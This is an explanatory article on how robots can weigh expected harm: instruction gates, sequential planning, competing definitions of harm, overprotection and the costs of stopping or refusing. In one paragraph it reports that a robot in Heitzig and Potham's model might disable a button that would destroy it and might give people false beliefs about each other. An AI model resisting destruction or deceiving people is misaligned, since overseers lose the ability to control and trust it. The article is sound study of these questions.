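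| | Household | Factory arm and delivery robot | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Cost-aware prompt | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Direct prompt | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Unguarded agent | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Three alternatives and six model configurations gave 18 comparisons on each set. CATWAY's loss was significantly lower in all 18 on household instructions, in 9 on the two new robots and in 10 on TRUST-NAV, and it was never significantly higher.

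The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any of the six configurations. Of the 852 decisions, 849 were immediate refusals and 3 were questions. The alternatives rarely executed unsafe instructions either. The direct prompt did so once in 852 decisions and the cost-aware prompt four times, and the difference between four and none is not statistically significant. Most of CATWAY's advantage therefore came from avoiding mistakes that do less harm. But it carried out only 72 per cent of the clear household instructions, against 92 per cent for the direct prompt, and needed eleven model answers per decision instead of one.

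CATWAY's gains were less convincing outside the household data. It beat the cost-aware prompt significantly in only two of six configurations on the new robots and two of six on TRUST-NAV. Another gate, fitted on the same household data, does not use the loss matrix and executes only when the model's answers leave "clear" as the single plausible condition. Its mean loss on the new robots was 0.053, almost the same as CATWAY's 0.052. The new sets were small and the factory and delivery instructions were easier for the models, so there was less room to improve and less chance of detecting an improvement.

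Derner scored every method with the same matrix that CATWAY uses to minimise expected loss, which gives CATWAY an advantage, although the cost-aware prompt had the matrix too. The ranking on household instructions stayed the same under ten other matrices. The test used only text, with scripted replies to the robot's questions, and no robot or simulator carried out a plan. The test provides good evidence that explicit losses can improve a robot's choices about instructions, but little evidence about physical injuries.

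### From one choice to a sequence

CATWAY and the care robot's threshold are both used to make one choice at a time, but choosing the best single step can lead to a poor plan. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook based on courses at Stanford University, gives the example of a robot crossing a grid from point a to point h, where each move has a cost. It can move first to b, at a cost of 5, or to d, at a cost of 8. A robot that looks only one move ahead goes to b. The lowest-cost route from there adds 17, for a total of 22, compared with a total of 18 through d.

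Dynamic programming finds the better route by working backwards from the goal. Point g is 2 away from h, and f is 3 away from g, so the cost from f is 5. Point e has a direct move to h for 8, but going through f costs only 2 + 5 = 7. Continuing in this way gives 10 from d and 17 from b. At a, the robot then only has to compare 8 + 10 with 5 + 17. When the results of actions are uncertain, the same method uses averages:

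least expected harm from a state = the minimum, over all actions, of (expected harm now + average least expected harm from the states that may follow)

This is a version of the Bellman equation. It matters most for the care robot when the robot is deciding whether to look again. Suppose another look takes half a second, and the delay makes catching a person who is really falling rougher, raising the harm from 2 to 6. The look will show whether the person has a hand on the rail, as 10 per cent of people who are falling do and 60 per cent of people who are not.

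At q = 0.2, the robot has an even chance of seeing a hand on the rail. If it sees one, q drops to 0.04, and standing still has an expected harm of 1.2. If it doesn't, q rises to 0.36, and a late catch has an expected harm of 0.36 × 6 + 0.64 × 3 = 4.08. The average expected harm of looking first is therefore 2.64, slightly lower than the 2.8 for catching at once. A robot that planned only one step ahead would treat looking as half a second of standing still, with an expected harm of 6, and would never look.

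Looking first reduces expected harm by 0.16, which is the value of information in this case. If a late catch did 7 units of harm instead of 6, the expected harm of looking first would rise to 2.82, and the robot should catch immediately. Planning over the sequence includes the harm caused by delay, which Winfield's rescuing robot did not account for.

The best plan here is "look, then stand still if there is a hand on the rail and catch if there isn't". As *Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (2026) points out, the best second action depends on what the first one reveals, so the plan can't be a fixed list of actions. Planners call such a plan a policy. Robots that search an area often move to whichever viewpoint looks best next instead of working out a policy like this. According to *ReSPIRe* (2025), that method is popular because it takes little computation, but it usually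 falls short in complex environments.

Looking one step ahead can also miss checks that help only in combination. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, study software agents that act on stored facts, such as a customer's address. Suppose an agent should send a valuable parcel only after confirming both the address and the recipient. Confirming just one would not change its decision, so each check looks worthless on its own. Their program considers single checks first and looks two steps ahead only if no single check is worth making. Over three runs of 640 test cases, its average results matched those of an exact planner with the same information.

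A little lookahead may therefore be enough for small problems, but it doesn't always help. Derner tried a version of CATWAY that judged each question by the expected loss from the decision after it. Over the whole exchange, its mean loss on household instructions was 0.637, against 0.615 for the one-step version, and the two were nearly equal on the new robots. The lookahead may not have helped because its forecast of the later loss was crude, using one average for each type of instruction.

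### Why exact planning is expensive

Some sequences are short enough to solve exactly. The planner in *Motion Belief Action* (2026) decides whether a robot should open a part, brace it, leave it alone, or nudge it to learn how easily it moves. There are at most three stages with two outcomes each, so the planner can work backwards through all of them.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. If n variables can each take M values, dynamic programming has to evaluate Mⁿ states at every step. An arm with seven joints and ten positions per joint has 10 million states. Adding ten possible speeds for each joint brings that to 100 trillion.

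Gammelli and colleagues note that the standard method also assumes the robot can observe the state. The care robot can't. It sees a lurch or a hand on a rail and has to infer whether the person is falling. Planners call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. One camera frame may not show whether the person is falling, so the best action can depend on everything the robot has seen and done so far. With two actions, ten distinguishable camera readings and ten decisions a second, there are about ten trillion (20¹⁰) possible histories after one second.

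The robot can replace the history with its current probability for each state. This works well for the care robot because it has only two states, so it needs to track only one probability, q, and a thousand evenly spaced values of q would probably be enough. However, the number of combinations of probabilities also grows exponentially with the number of states.

No algorithm is likely to remove the difficulty in general. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) cites a 1987 proof that exact planning for POMDPs is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes a huge amount of time. Later work showed that even finding a nearly optimal plan is hard in the worst case.

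Better sensors make the problem easier. Dobson and colleagues consider robots that, whatever the true state, can guess it from a single observation with at least some fixed probability of being right. If that probability is 0.5 and the guesses are independent, the chance that the last ten were all wrong is about 0.1 per cent. The robot doesn't know which guess was right, but it can track how likely each one is to be right and largely summarise the older history. Their algorithm finds a nearly optimal plan in quasipolynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time but faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

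Working robots only approximate the action with the least expected harm. In the usual method, as *Tru-POMDP* (2025) describes it, the robot uses its current probabilities to simulate a tree of possible actions and observations. It carries out only the first action of the best plan, then plans again, perhaps once a second. The planner in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) saves time by branching on an observation only where knowing it would be useful, which lets it plan further ahead.

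A robot that plans this way minimises expected harm only over the futures it has time to simulate. A falling person can hit the floor in about a second, which leaves time for perhaps one round of planning. For a choice that fast, the robot would probably do better using a threshold its designers calculated beforehand, such as 3/31.

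## What counts as harm, and compared with what

The care robot's table compares every outcome with being unhurt. Catching a falling person scores 2 because the grip bruises them, while hitting the floor scores 30. But it is odd to say that the robot harmed someone by catching them when they would otherwise have hit the floor. If harm instead means being worse off than one would otherwise have been, the bruise doesn't count as harm, and the robot's sums change.

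Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a driverless car that finds a stationary car ahead of it on a highway. The driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over, and the crash is 8 seconds away. The driverless car steers into the safety fence and injures Bob, though both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries if it had done nothing. Bob says the car harmed him, because he could have swerved round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. The car helped Bob compared with doing nothing, but harmed him compared with the swerve he says he would have made. Somebody has to choose a default, the action or level of well-being against which to measure harm, because the facts of the crash don't determine which comparison to use.

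### Harm measured against a default action

The most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy is the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an action harms someone if and only if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this account into a formula that compares the chosen action with a default action, which need not be doing nothing. The default might be a placebo when assessing a new drug, or the standard treatment when assessing a doctor accused of negligence.

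In each possible state of the world, compare how well off the person is under the chosen action with how well off they would be under the default. If the default would have been better, the shortfall is the harm. If it would have been worse, the gain is the benefit. Then average over the states:

expected counterfactual harm = average of max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)

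expected benefit = average of max(0, utility under the action − utility under the default)

In any one state, either the harm or the benefit is zero, so benefit minus harm is just the difference in utility. Averaging gives Richens and colleagues' first theorem:

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

An agent that maximises expected utility will accept an extra unit of expected harm in return for an extra unit of expected benefit. Many people think a doctor or a robot should be more reluctant than that. For such cases, Richens and colleagues propose the harm-penalised utility, U − λh, where U is utility, h is counterfactual harm and λ (lambda) is the agent's aversion to harm. At λ = 0 the agent maximises ordinary expected utility. At λ = 1 it needs two units of benefit to offset each unit of harm.

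They tried this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials, with taking no drug as the default. The dose with the greatest average improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A slightly lower dose could remove 90 per cent of the expected harm while losing only 2 per cent of the average improvement.

Penalising risk in general would lead to different choices than penalising harm. In another of their examples, Alice has put $80 into the stock market and asks an AI assistant to manage it. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a clever trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, and if it is cautious enough it cancels the investment. It treats the market's swings as though it had caused them. An assistant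 that penalises counterfactual harm never cancels, and takes the certain $10 once λ is above about 12.

### Harm measured against a default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, which has an expanded version from 2026, replace the default action with a default utility. This is a level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect, and it may vary with the context. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and some alternative would have been better for them:

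harm = max(0, min(default utility, utility under the alternative) − actual utility)

The calculation covers every alternative and uses the one that gives the largest harm. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100 and the customary tip is 20 per cent. A diner with $30 who leaves $20 could have made the waiter better off, but hasn't harmed him. A diner with only $5 who leaves $1 has harmed him by $4, the amount held back.

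Changing the default utility can reverse a decision. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a drug keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery restores full health, with a utility of 1, but has a small probability p of killing the patient. If the default is full health, the drug's expected harm is 0.5 and the surgery's is p, so the doctor operates. If the patient has got used to the drug and the default is 0.5, the drug does no harm and the surgery's expected harm is 0.5p, so the doctor prescribes the drug. Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage because it captures the idea of not gambling with an outcome that is good enough. But the second default rules out surgery even if p is one in a billion, which is hard to accept if the patient wants to be well.

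The two groups also disagree about causation. Richens and colleagues use the "but-for" test: an action causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives the example of a military drone that bombs a camp it mistakes for a rebel base. The camp is full of refugees, whom the rebels were about to kill anyway. The refugees would have died even without the bomb, so by the but-for test the drone did them no harm. Beckers and colleagues use a wider definition, which allows some facts to be held at their actual values. If we hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not attack, the refugees would have lived without the bomb, so the bomb caused their deaths.

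Richens and colleagues can also find harm in such cases, by leaving out the effect that an action has through other people's behaviour. They object that the wider definition finds harm where there is none. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning, his officer stays on the bank, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had swum out, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed that the second sniper did not fire, the rescue succeeds, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death. By the same reasoning, a robot could count as harming someone by not attempting a rescue that was bound to fail. Both approaches seem to need a human judgement about which facts to hold fixed.

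### Two treatments for one disease

An example from Richens and colleagues shows how much the two definitions can differ. A disease kills half of the patients who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80 per cent survival rate, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1, a preference that survival rates alone can't explain.

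If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms 10 per cent of patients, who are the half of the allergic group that would have recovered untreated. The theorem still holds. Treatment 1 benefits 30 per cent of patients and treatment 2 benefits 40 per cent, so after subtracting the harms, each raises survival by 30 percentage points.

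Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default utility and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. Of the 20 per cent of patients who die after treatment 1, four in five would have survived with treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16 per cent. Treatment 2 also kills 20 per cent of patients, and it harms all of them. The four-point gap comes entirely from using a wider definition of causation than the but-for test. One in five of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have died whatever the doctor did, so the but-for test would not count them as harmed, and the figure would be 16 per cent for both treatments.

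They object to using no treatment as the default mainly because a doctor who treats nobody then harms nobody. If treatment 2 were the only one available, a hospital that minimised counterfactual harm would send every patient home, and 30 more in every hundred would die than if they were treated. By their own definition, when both treatments are available, sending everyone home harms the 46 per cent of patients who die but whom at least one treatment would have cured.

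This is a decisive objection to minimising only counterfactual harm. But Richens and colleagues recommend the harm-penalised utility, which also counts benefits. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the hospital treats patients if λ is below 3. At λ = 10, one of the values in the aripiprazole study, it would still treat no one.

Richens and colleagues reply that medicine normally measures a drug's harms against a placebo, and that a drug which helps less than the best alternative is less beneficial, not harmful. They add that the default is only a point of comparison, and that using it implies no moral approval. This is a good answer for judging how dangerous a drug is, but a worse one when a machine will act on the measurement.

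### What the care robot does under each default

The care robot's scores are harms, so its utilities are the same numbers with a minus sign. If the default is standing still, catching makes a person worse off only if they were not falling, and then by 3 units. At q = 0.2, catching has an expected counterfactual harm of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Standing still has an expected counterfactual harm of 0 because it is the default, so a robot that minimised counterfactual harm would never catch anyone.

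Other defaults give other results:

| Default | Expected harm of catching at q = 0.2 | Expected harm of standing still at q = 0.2 | When the robot catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 2.4 | 0 | Never |
| Catching | 0 | 5.6 | At any q above 0 |
| Being unhurt (a score of 0) | 2.4 | 5.6 | When q is above 3/31 |
| Being no worse off than after a needless grab (a score of 3) | 0 | 5.4 | At any q above 0 |

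The first two rows show a general problem. The default action always has zero counterfactual harm, so a robot that minimises only counterfactual harm can choose it whatever its sensors detect.

Counting benefits fixes this. With standing still as the default, catching has an expected benefit of 0.2 × 28 = 5.6, more than twice its expected harm of 2.4. The harm-penalised utility is −2.8 − 2.4λ for catching and −6 for standing still, so the robot catches when λ is below about 1.33. If λ is 9, each unit of counterfactual harm counts tenfold, and the robot catches only when q is above about 52 per cent. This threshold is still lower than the 75 per cent that came from counting every injury from the robot's grip tenfold, because a bruise to a person saved from a fall no longer counts as a harm.

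If the default utility is that of being unhurt, the threshold is again 3/31. When the default is at least as good as every possible outcome, an action's harm is its shortfall from the best available action (setting aside cases like the drone's). The action with the smallest average shortfall also has the highest expected utility. The original table, which scores outcomes against being unhurt, therefore gives the right decisions even though it counts the rescued person's bruise as a harm.

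A designer who wants a default action instead has to decide what the robot owes people. Richens and colleagues contrast a bystander, who fails to benefit a patient by not treating them, with a doctor, who harms the patient by withholding treatment that clinical guidelines require. A care robot bought to prevent falls is more like the doctor, which suggests catching as the default. But a robot that minimised harm against that default would grab everyone it could reach. The default could also be a policy, such as catching whenever a competent carer would, but designers who knew when a competent carer would catch could program the robot to do that without calculating harm.

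Averages also leave out how many people end up worse off. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate of an action as the proportion of individuals who do worse under it than they would under an alternative with a worse average outcome. At q = 0.2, catching has a harm rate of 80 per cent.

### More than two actions

A robot that can also call out or move closer has to rank several actions, and some measures of counterfactual harm can't do that consistently. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give an invented example with three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis, an infection that is not yet active:

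- no treatment: one-sixth of patients die within a year and the rest still have latent tuberculosis;
- strong antibiotics: half are cured with side effects, and half develop tuberculosis that resists strong drugs;
- weak antibiotics: one-sixth are cured without side effects, and the rest develop tuberculosis that resists only weak drugs.

The outcomes rank from death (worst) to a cure without side effects (best), with latent tuberculosis above both resistant kinds. Under this ranking, strong antibiotics give a better outcome than no treatment for between a half and two-thirds of patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for the same proportion. But leaving patients untreated gives a better outcome than weak antibiotics for between two-thirds and five-sixths of them. A hospital that switched whenever a new option helped at least as many people as it harmed would go from no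 treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

The circle appears because the measure counts how many people are worse off but not by how much, and because the default changes after each switch. If the hospital gave each outcome a utility and compared averages, it would get a consistent ranking, although one that depends on the utilities. Richens and colleagues' formula also measures the size of each harm. If the default stays fixed, every action gets a single score and no circle can arise, so a robot's default should not be whatever it did last.

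The example gives ranges because a trial shows how many patients do well on each treatment, but not how the same patient would have done on both. Sawant and Stensrud point out that even a perfect trial can only bound the proportion of patients harmed, unless researchers add assumptions they cannot test. The care robot avoids this problem only because its table specifies what would happen under each action. In a real care home, once a robot has caught someone, nobody may find out whether that person would have fallen.

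### A car that drives too slowly

Even with a sensible default, minimising harm alone can give results that people dislike. Beckers and colleagues imagine a manufacturer choosing a speed for its driverless cars. One trip in a million ends in a fatal crash at the speed limit, compared with one in two million at 80 per cent of the limit. Most people prefer to travel at the limit, even after hearing these figures. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9, and a fatal crash −1,000,000.

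With a default utility of 1, the expected harm is about 0.5 for driving at the limit and 0.1 for driving slower. If the default is lowered to 0.9, a slow trip no longer counts as harm, while the expected harm of driving at the limit stays at about 0.5. Maximising expected utility also favours the slower speed, so minimising harm is not the only rule that disagrees with passengers.

Beckers and colleagues' remedy is probability weighting. Before multiplying by the harm, the manufacturer passes each probability through a function w, chosen to reflect how people treat risks:

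weighted expected harm = sum over states of w(probability of the state) × harm in that state

If w reduces a probability of one in two million to zero and leaves near-certainties almost unchanged, driving at the limit has a weighted harm of 0, while driving slower still has 0.1. The cars therefore drive at the limit.

The function can also work the other way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overweighted the chance of another attack, and more people died as a result. Beckers and colleagues use such reversals to explain a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. People seem untroubled when five million people each take a one-in-a-million risk of death by driving to buy headache tablets, but appalled when a poisonous gas exposes as many people to the same risk. Driving is familiar, so people treat its risk as zero,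 but they exaggerate the risk from the gas.

This weighting plausibly describes how people think, but it is a much less attractive rule for a manufacturer. Over a billion trips, the cars would kill about 1,000 people at the speed limit and 500 at the lower speed, and the weighting removes that difference from the calculation. The effect might be even worse for a care robot. Falls are familiar and grabs by robots are not, so a robot using its users' weights would probably stand still too often.

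Beckers and colleagues suggest that people may accept higher risks from activities they regard as part of a normal life. If so, the manufacturer can put a higher value on those activities without changing the probabilities. Raising the penalty for a slow trip from 0.1 to above about 0.5 makes driving at the limit the better choice. Counting the benefit of speed therefore answers the objection, and the manufacturer must then state how much delay it thinks is worth a life.

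### Protecting people too much

The more common worry about robots that minimise harm is that they would confine people for their own good. Scientific American's *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans* gives the example of the film *I, Robot*, in which robots lock people up to minimise overall harm to humanity.

Suppose a care robot looks after a resident who wants to go for a walk. She has a 1 per cent chance of falling if she goes and a 0.1 per cent chance if she stays in her chair. At 30 units of harm per fall, the expected harm is 0.3 for the walk and 0.03 for the chair, so a robot that counted only injuries would keep the door shut every day. A default of letting people do as they wish would prevent this, but it would also prevent the robot from catching someone who is falling.

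A better solution is to count lost freedom as a harm. If missing the walk harms the resident by more than 0.27 units, less than a tenth of the harm of a needless grab, the robot should open the door. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, supports a broad list of harms. It includes psychological harm, social disruption and loss of trust as well as injury, and its principles include preserving people's dignity and agency.

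It matters a good deal who sets the numbers. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports on a robot that would guide residents to a therapy room. Every group of stakeholders was severely concerned about falls on the way, and one caregiver called residents' safety the care team's "top priority". People held responsible for falls have good reason to fear them, and may undervalue a walk they are not taking themselves.

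An article in The Conversation, written for the 75th anniversary of Asimov's "Runaround", argues that the older person should decide. Someone over 65 can rationally prefer the after-effects of a fall to constant monitoring and protection. A care robot meant to help people stay independent must let them take some risks, including a steep walk. The article says that everyone should respect a competent adult's choice as long as it leads to only minor injury, and that this includes not telling other people.

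Assigning a value to freedom does not fully answer this objection. If the chance of a fall on the walk were 20 per cent, the expected harm would be 6, and a robot that valued the walk at 2 would shut the door. Someone with a right to take the risk can reply that the robot should not weigh it at all. Letting residents set the value of their own freedom would largely answer the objection, at least where nobody else is in danger. The article's limit is harder to apply, because nobody knows before a fall whether the injury will be minor. A robot that respects her choice to walk can still catch her if she falls, since most people who choose to risk a fall would presumably want to be caught.

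### Keeping people's options open

A more radical proposal is to stop measuring harm and instead protect people's ability to act. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, recommend that robots maintain the "empowerment" of the people around them as well as their own. Empowerment here measures how much a person's choice of actions can affect what happens next. If someone can reliably bring about any one of eight different outcomes, their empowerment is three bits, because 2³ = 8. If they are locked in a room where nothing they do makes a difference, it is zero.

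In a Scientific American essay, one of the Hertfordshire researchers behind the empowerment principle explains that opening a locked door increases a person's empowerment, restraining them reduces it for a while, and a serious injury may destroy it. A robot following the principle would usually avoid pushing people but could push someone out of the way of a falling object. It would not confine everyone, because confinement also reduces empowerment. The researcher acknowledges that the team still had much work to do before the principle could run efficiently on any robot and reliably produce good behaviour. Salge and Polani's demonstrations were proof-of-principle scenarios.

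In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) argue that the original measure leaves out what people might want and the mistakes they make. A robot maximising it would offer as many options as possible, even if the person could no longer choose sensibly among them. In their alternative, the robot considers a wide range of goals that a person might have and estimates the probability that the person will achieve each one, with a discount for delay. It then squares these probabilities (in the version they favour), adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2, which gives the person's power in bits. Ignoring delay, someone who is certain to achieve any one of eight goals has a power of three bits. If each attempt has only an even chance of success, the sum is 8 × 0.25 = 2 and the power is one bit.

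In Heitzig and Potham's simple models, the robot's behaviour is mostly sensible. If a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, for example, the robot typically asks them to confirm once before it does something irreversible. It would usually let people pause it, but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help. Heitzig and Potham add that it might give people false beliefs about each other if that made those people's goals easier to achieve. They have not yet tested the measure in large environments with real people.

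This approach does not get rid of overprotection either. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to give someone the means to harm themselves only if it believes they most probably won't do so. An injury reduces a person's future options, so the robot still has to weigh today's walk against the mobility a fall could take away. This is much the same comparison as before, in different units, and the resident may still disagree with the robot's decision.

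Helping one person can also reduce what others are able to do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes blocking people's way. When the assistant acted for the user alone, the bystander lost empowerment in between 27 and 96 per cent of the worlds, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues had to measure this loss against a default, such as an assistant that acts at random. A bystander who is worse off than with a random assistant might still be better off than with no assistant, so measuring empowerment instead of injury still requires choosing a default.

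## The harm done by stopping, refusing or standing still

Engineers usually design robots to stop when something goes wrong. That is nearly always right for a welding arm behind a fence, but stopping can hurt people when a robot is holding somebody up, blocking an ambulance or balancing on two legs. The null action can serve as a baseline for measuring harm, but it also needs its own harm estimate.

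### Five ways of doing nothing

"Doing nothing" can mean at least five things:

- refusing, where the robot never starts the task and people lose whatever the task would have done for them;
- pausing, where the robot may carry on later and the harm comes from the delay;
- holding position, where the motors stay on and lock the robot in its current pose;
- cutting power, where anything the motors were supporting may drop;
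- handing over, where the robot waits for a person to decide or take control.

CATWAY's loss matrix counted refusing a clear instruction as a loss, and the care robot's second look carried a loss for delay. The harm of holding position depends on where the robot is when it locks. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, a standard for industrial robots, separates two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the robot pushes a person, who can move away. In quasi-static contact, it clamps a hand or another body part, and the person can't escape. An arm that locks after bumping a shoulder probably does no further harm, but one that locks while trapping a hand against a table keeps pressing on it.

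The harm done by stopping depends just as much on timing. Suppose somebody presses a button that cuts power to the care robot's arms. If the arms are still at its sides and q is 0.2, the expected harm is 6, the same as for standing still. A second later, the arms may be carrying the person's full weight, in which case the person was almost certainly falling. Cutting power then drops them, and the expected harm is about 30. Once the person is sitting in a chair, the expected harm is about 0. A designer who stores a single value for the harm of stopping will have the wrong number most of the time.

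### Freezing in a crowd

Some robots stop because they calculate that no path is safe. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. A robot crossing a busy room predicts where each person will walk and looks for a path that avoids them all. The predictions get less certain the further ahead they go. If the robot's estimate of someone's speed could be wrong by 0.3 metres per second either way, its forecast of where they will be in five seconds could be wrong by 1.5 metres either way. With enough people in the room, the places where somebody might be cover the whole floor, so every path looks unsafe and the robot freezes or swerves needlessly.

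The obvious remedy is better prediction, and many researchers tried it. Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty has little to do with the problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), sets out the reasoning. The robot chooses the path with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of a path = average, over the ways the crowd might move, of (length of the path + penalties for collisions)

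Even a robot that knew exactly where everyone would walk would freeze once the room was full enough. It would have to find a path between fixed tracks, and as more people enter a room of fixed size, their tracks fill the floor and even the best path becomes arbitrarily bad. Uncertainty makes the robot freeze sooner, because it spreads each person's predicted position over more of the floor. Even in a sparse crowd, a few people walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder can force it to go all the way round them, although they would have let it through.

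The mistake is to predict people as though the robot were not there. People get through crowds because everyone makes a little room for everyone else. Trautman's model treats the robot as one more walker and predicts all the paths together. It begins with a separate prediction for each walker and then multiplies the probability of each combined future by a factor that depends on the distance d between walkers:

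factor = 1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here h sets how much space people keep and α sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two walkers are in the same spot and close to 1 if they are far apart. This makes futures in which people walk into each other or the robot very improbable.

Trautman considered a simpler fix, assuming that everybody gives way to the robot, but rejected it because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, the robot predicts some cooperation but checks whether it happens. If a person keeps coming, the robot revises its prediction and goes round them.

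Trautman tested the idea over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy times. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the fullest version of the model did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that expected no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This more cautious assumption about people made the planner more dangerous, because a robot that finds no safe path may take an erratic one. In one run, a robot trying to make way for people drove into a wall.

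Later researchers have mostly kept the idea that people react to robots, and added ways to use it. In *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the robot looks for a group of pedestrians going roughly its way and follows them. One program, trained by trial and error, picks the point to follow, and another plans the next few movements safely. In tests on recorded and synthetic crowds, the robot froze less and travelled more safely and efficiently than it did with the other methods tested. Another approach is to ignore people who aren't relevant. *TASC* (2026) describes an earlier system that scores each neighbour's relevance and, in one of its layers, disregards anyone scoring more than one standard deviation below the average.

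It is hard to say how far this work has solved the problem, because so much of the testing takes place in simulation. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) reports tests with 20 simulated people in a 12-metre square. That is about 0.14 people per square metre, roughly a seventh of the density in Trautman's dining hall at its fullest. The simulated people avoid each other but never react to the robot, so it can't succeed by forcing people to move aside. This is a sensible precaution, but it also removes the cooperation that Trautman found essential. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) adds that many reports of demonstrations in dense crowds omit how the robot copes with crowds denser than those its developers used.

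A robot that relies on people to cooperate also shifts some of the work of avoiding collisions onto them. That seems fine in a student canteen, but some people in a care home corridor can't step aside quickly, and a robot trained around students would overestimate how fast they can move.

### Two ways to stop a car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Fox Business's *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the findings of Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired to investigate. The taxi's left wheel ran over the woman before the car stopped. The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car set off for the kerb instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7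 miles per hour. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error kept the software from detecting this.

Pulling over is often better than stopping in traffic, where the car may cause another crash. Cruise told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in a recall report that its software chose whether to pull over or stay still after a collision based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. NHTSA (2023) warned in its recall notice that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury.

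Under the minimum-expected-harm rule, the car would have compared the two kinds of stop directly. Suppose dragging somebody is 200 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes (an invented figure). The car should then stay put whenever there is more than a 0.5 per cent chance that a person is underneath it. The car's laser sensor had just stopped detecting a pedestrian, so the probability was surely far higher. Software that picks the most likely type of collision and carries out the response for that type never makes this comparison, so it can be right about most collisions and still do terrible harm in the rest.

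Nine months after recalling its software because a car might move when it should have stayed still, Cruise recalled it again for unnecessary braking. The official record of the August 2024 recall, *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), covers 1,194 vehicles that might brake without warning when a car or cyclist came up behind them.

Under "passive safety", a common engineering definition, a robot is safe if it is always stationary by the time anything hits it. A car that stops suddenly in front of a cyclist meets that definition, even if the cyclist cannot avoid hitting it. A stricter version, "passive friendly safety", also requires the robot to leave others enough room to brake. This version is clearly better, but it requires the robot to predict what other people can do, which brings back the uncertainty that stopping was meant to avoid.

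### Waiting for an answer

Handing over to a person is probably the most respectable kind of null action, and it usually does very little harm. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company set up these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution".

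Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that at about 5 pm the requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

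A small excess of requests can produce a long wait. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute (again an invented figure). If 15 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour a car that asks has 300 others ahead of it and waits 15 minutes. The expected harm of asking, almost nothing at first, is then considerable. No single car could detect this change with its own sensors, because it depends on how many other cars are asking.

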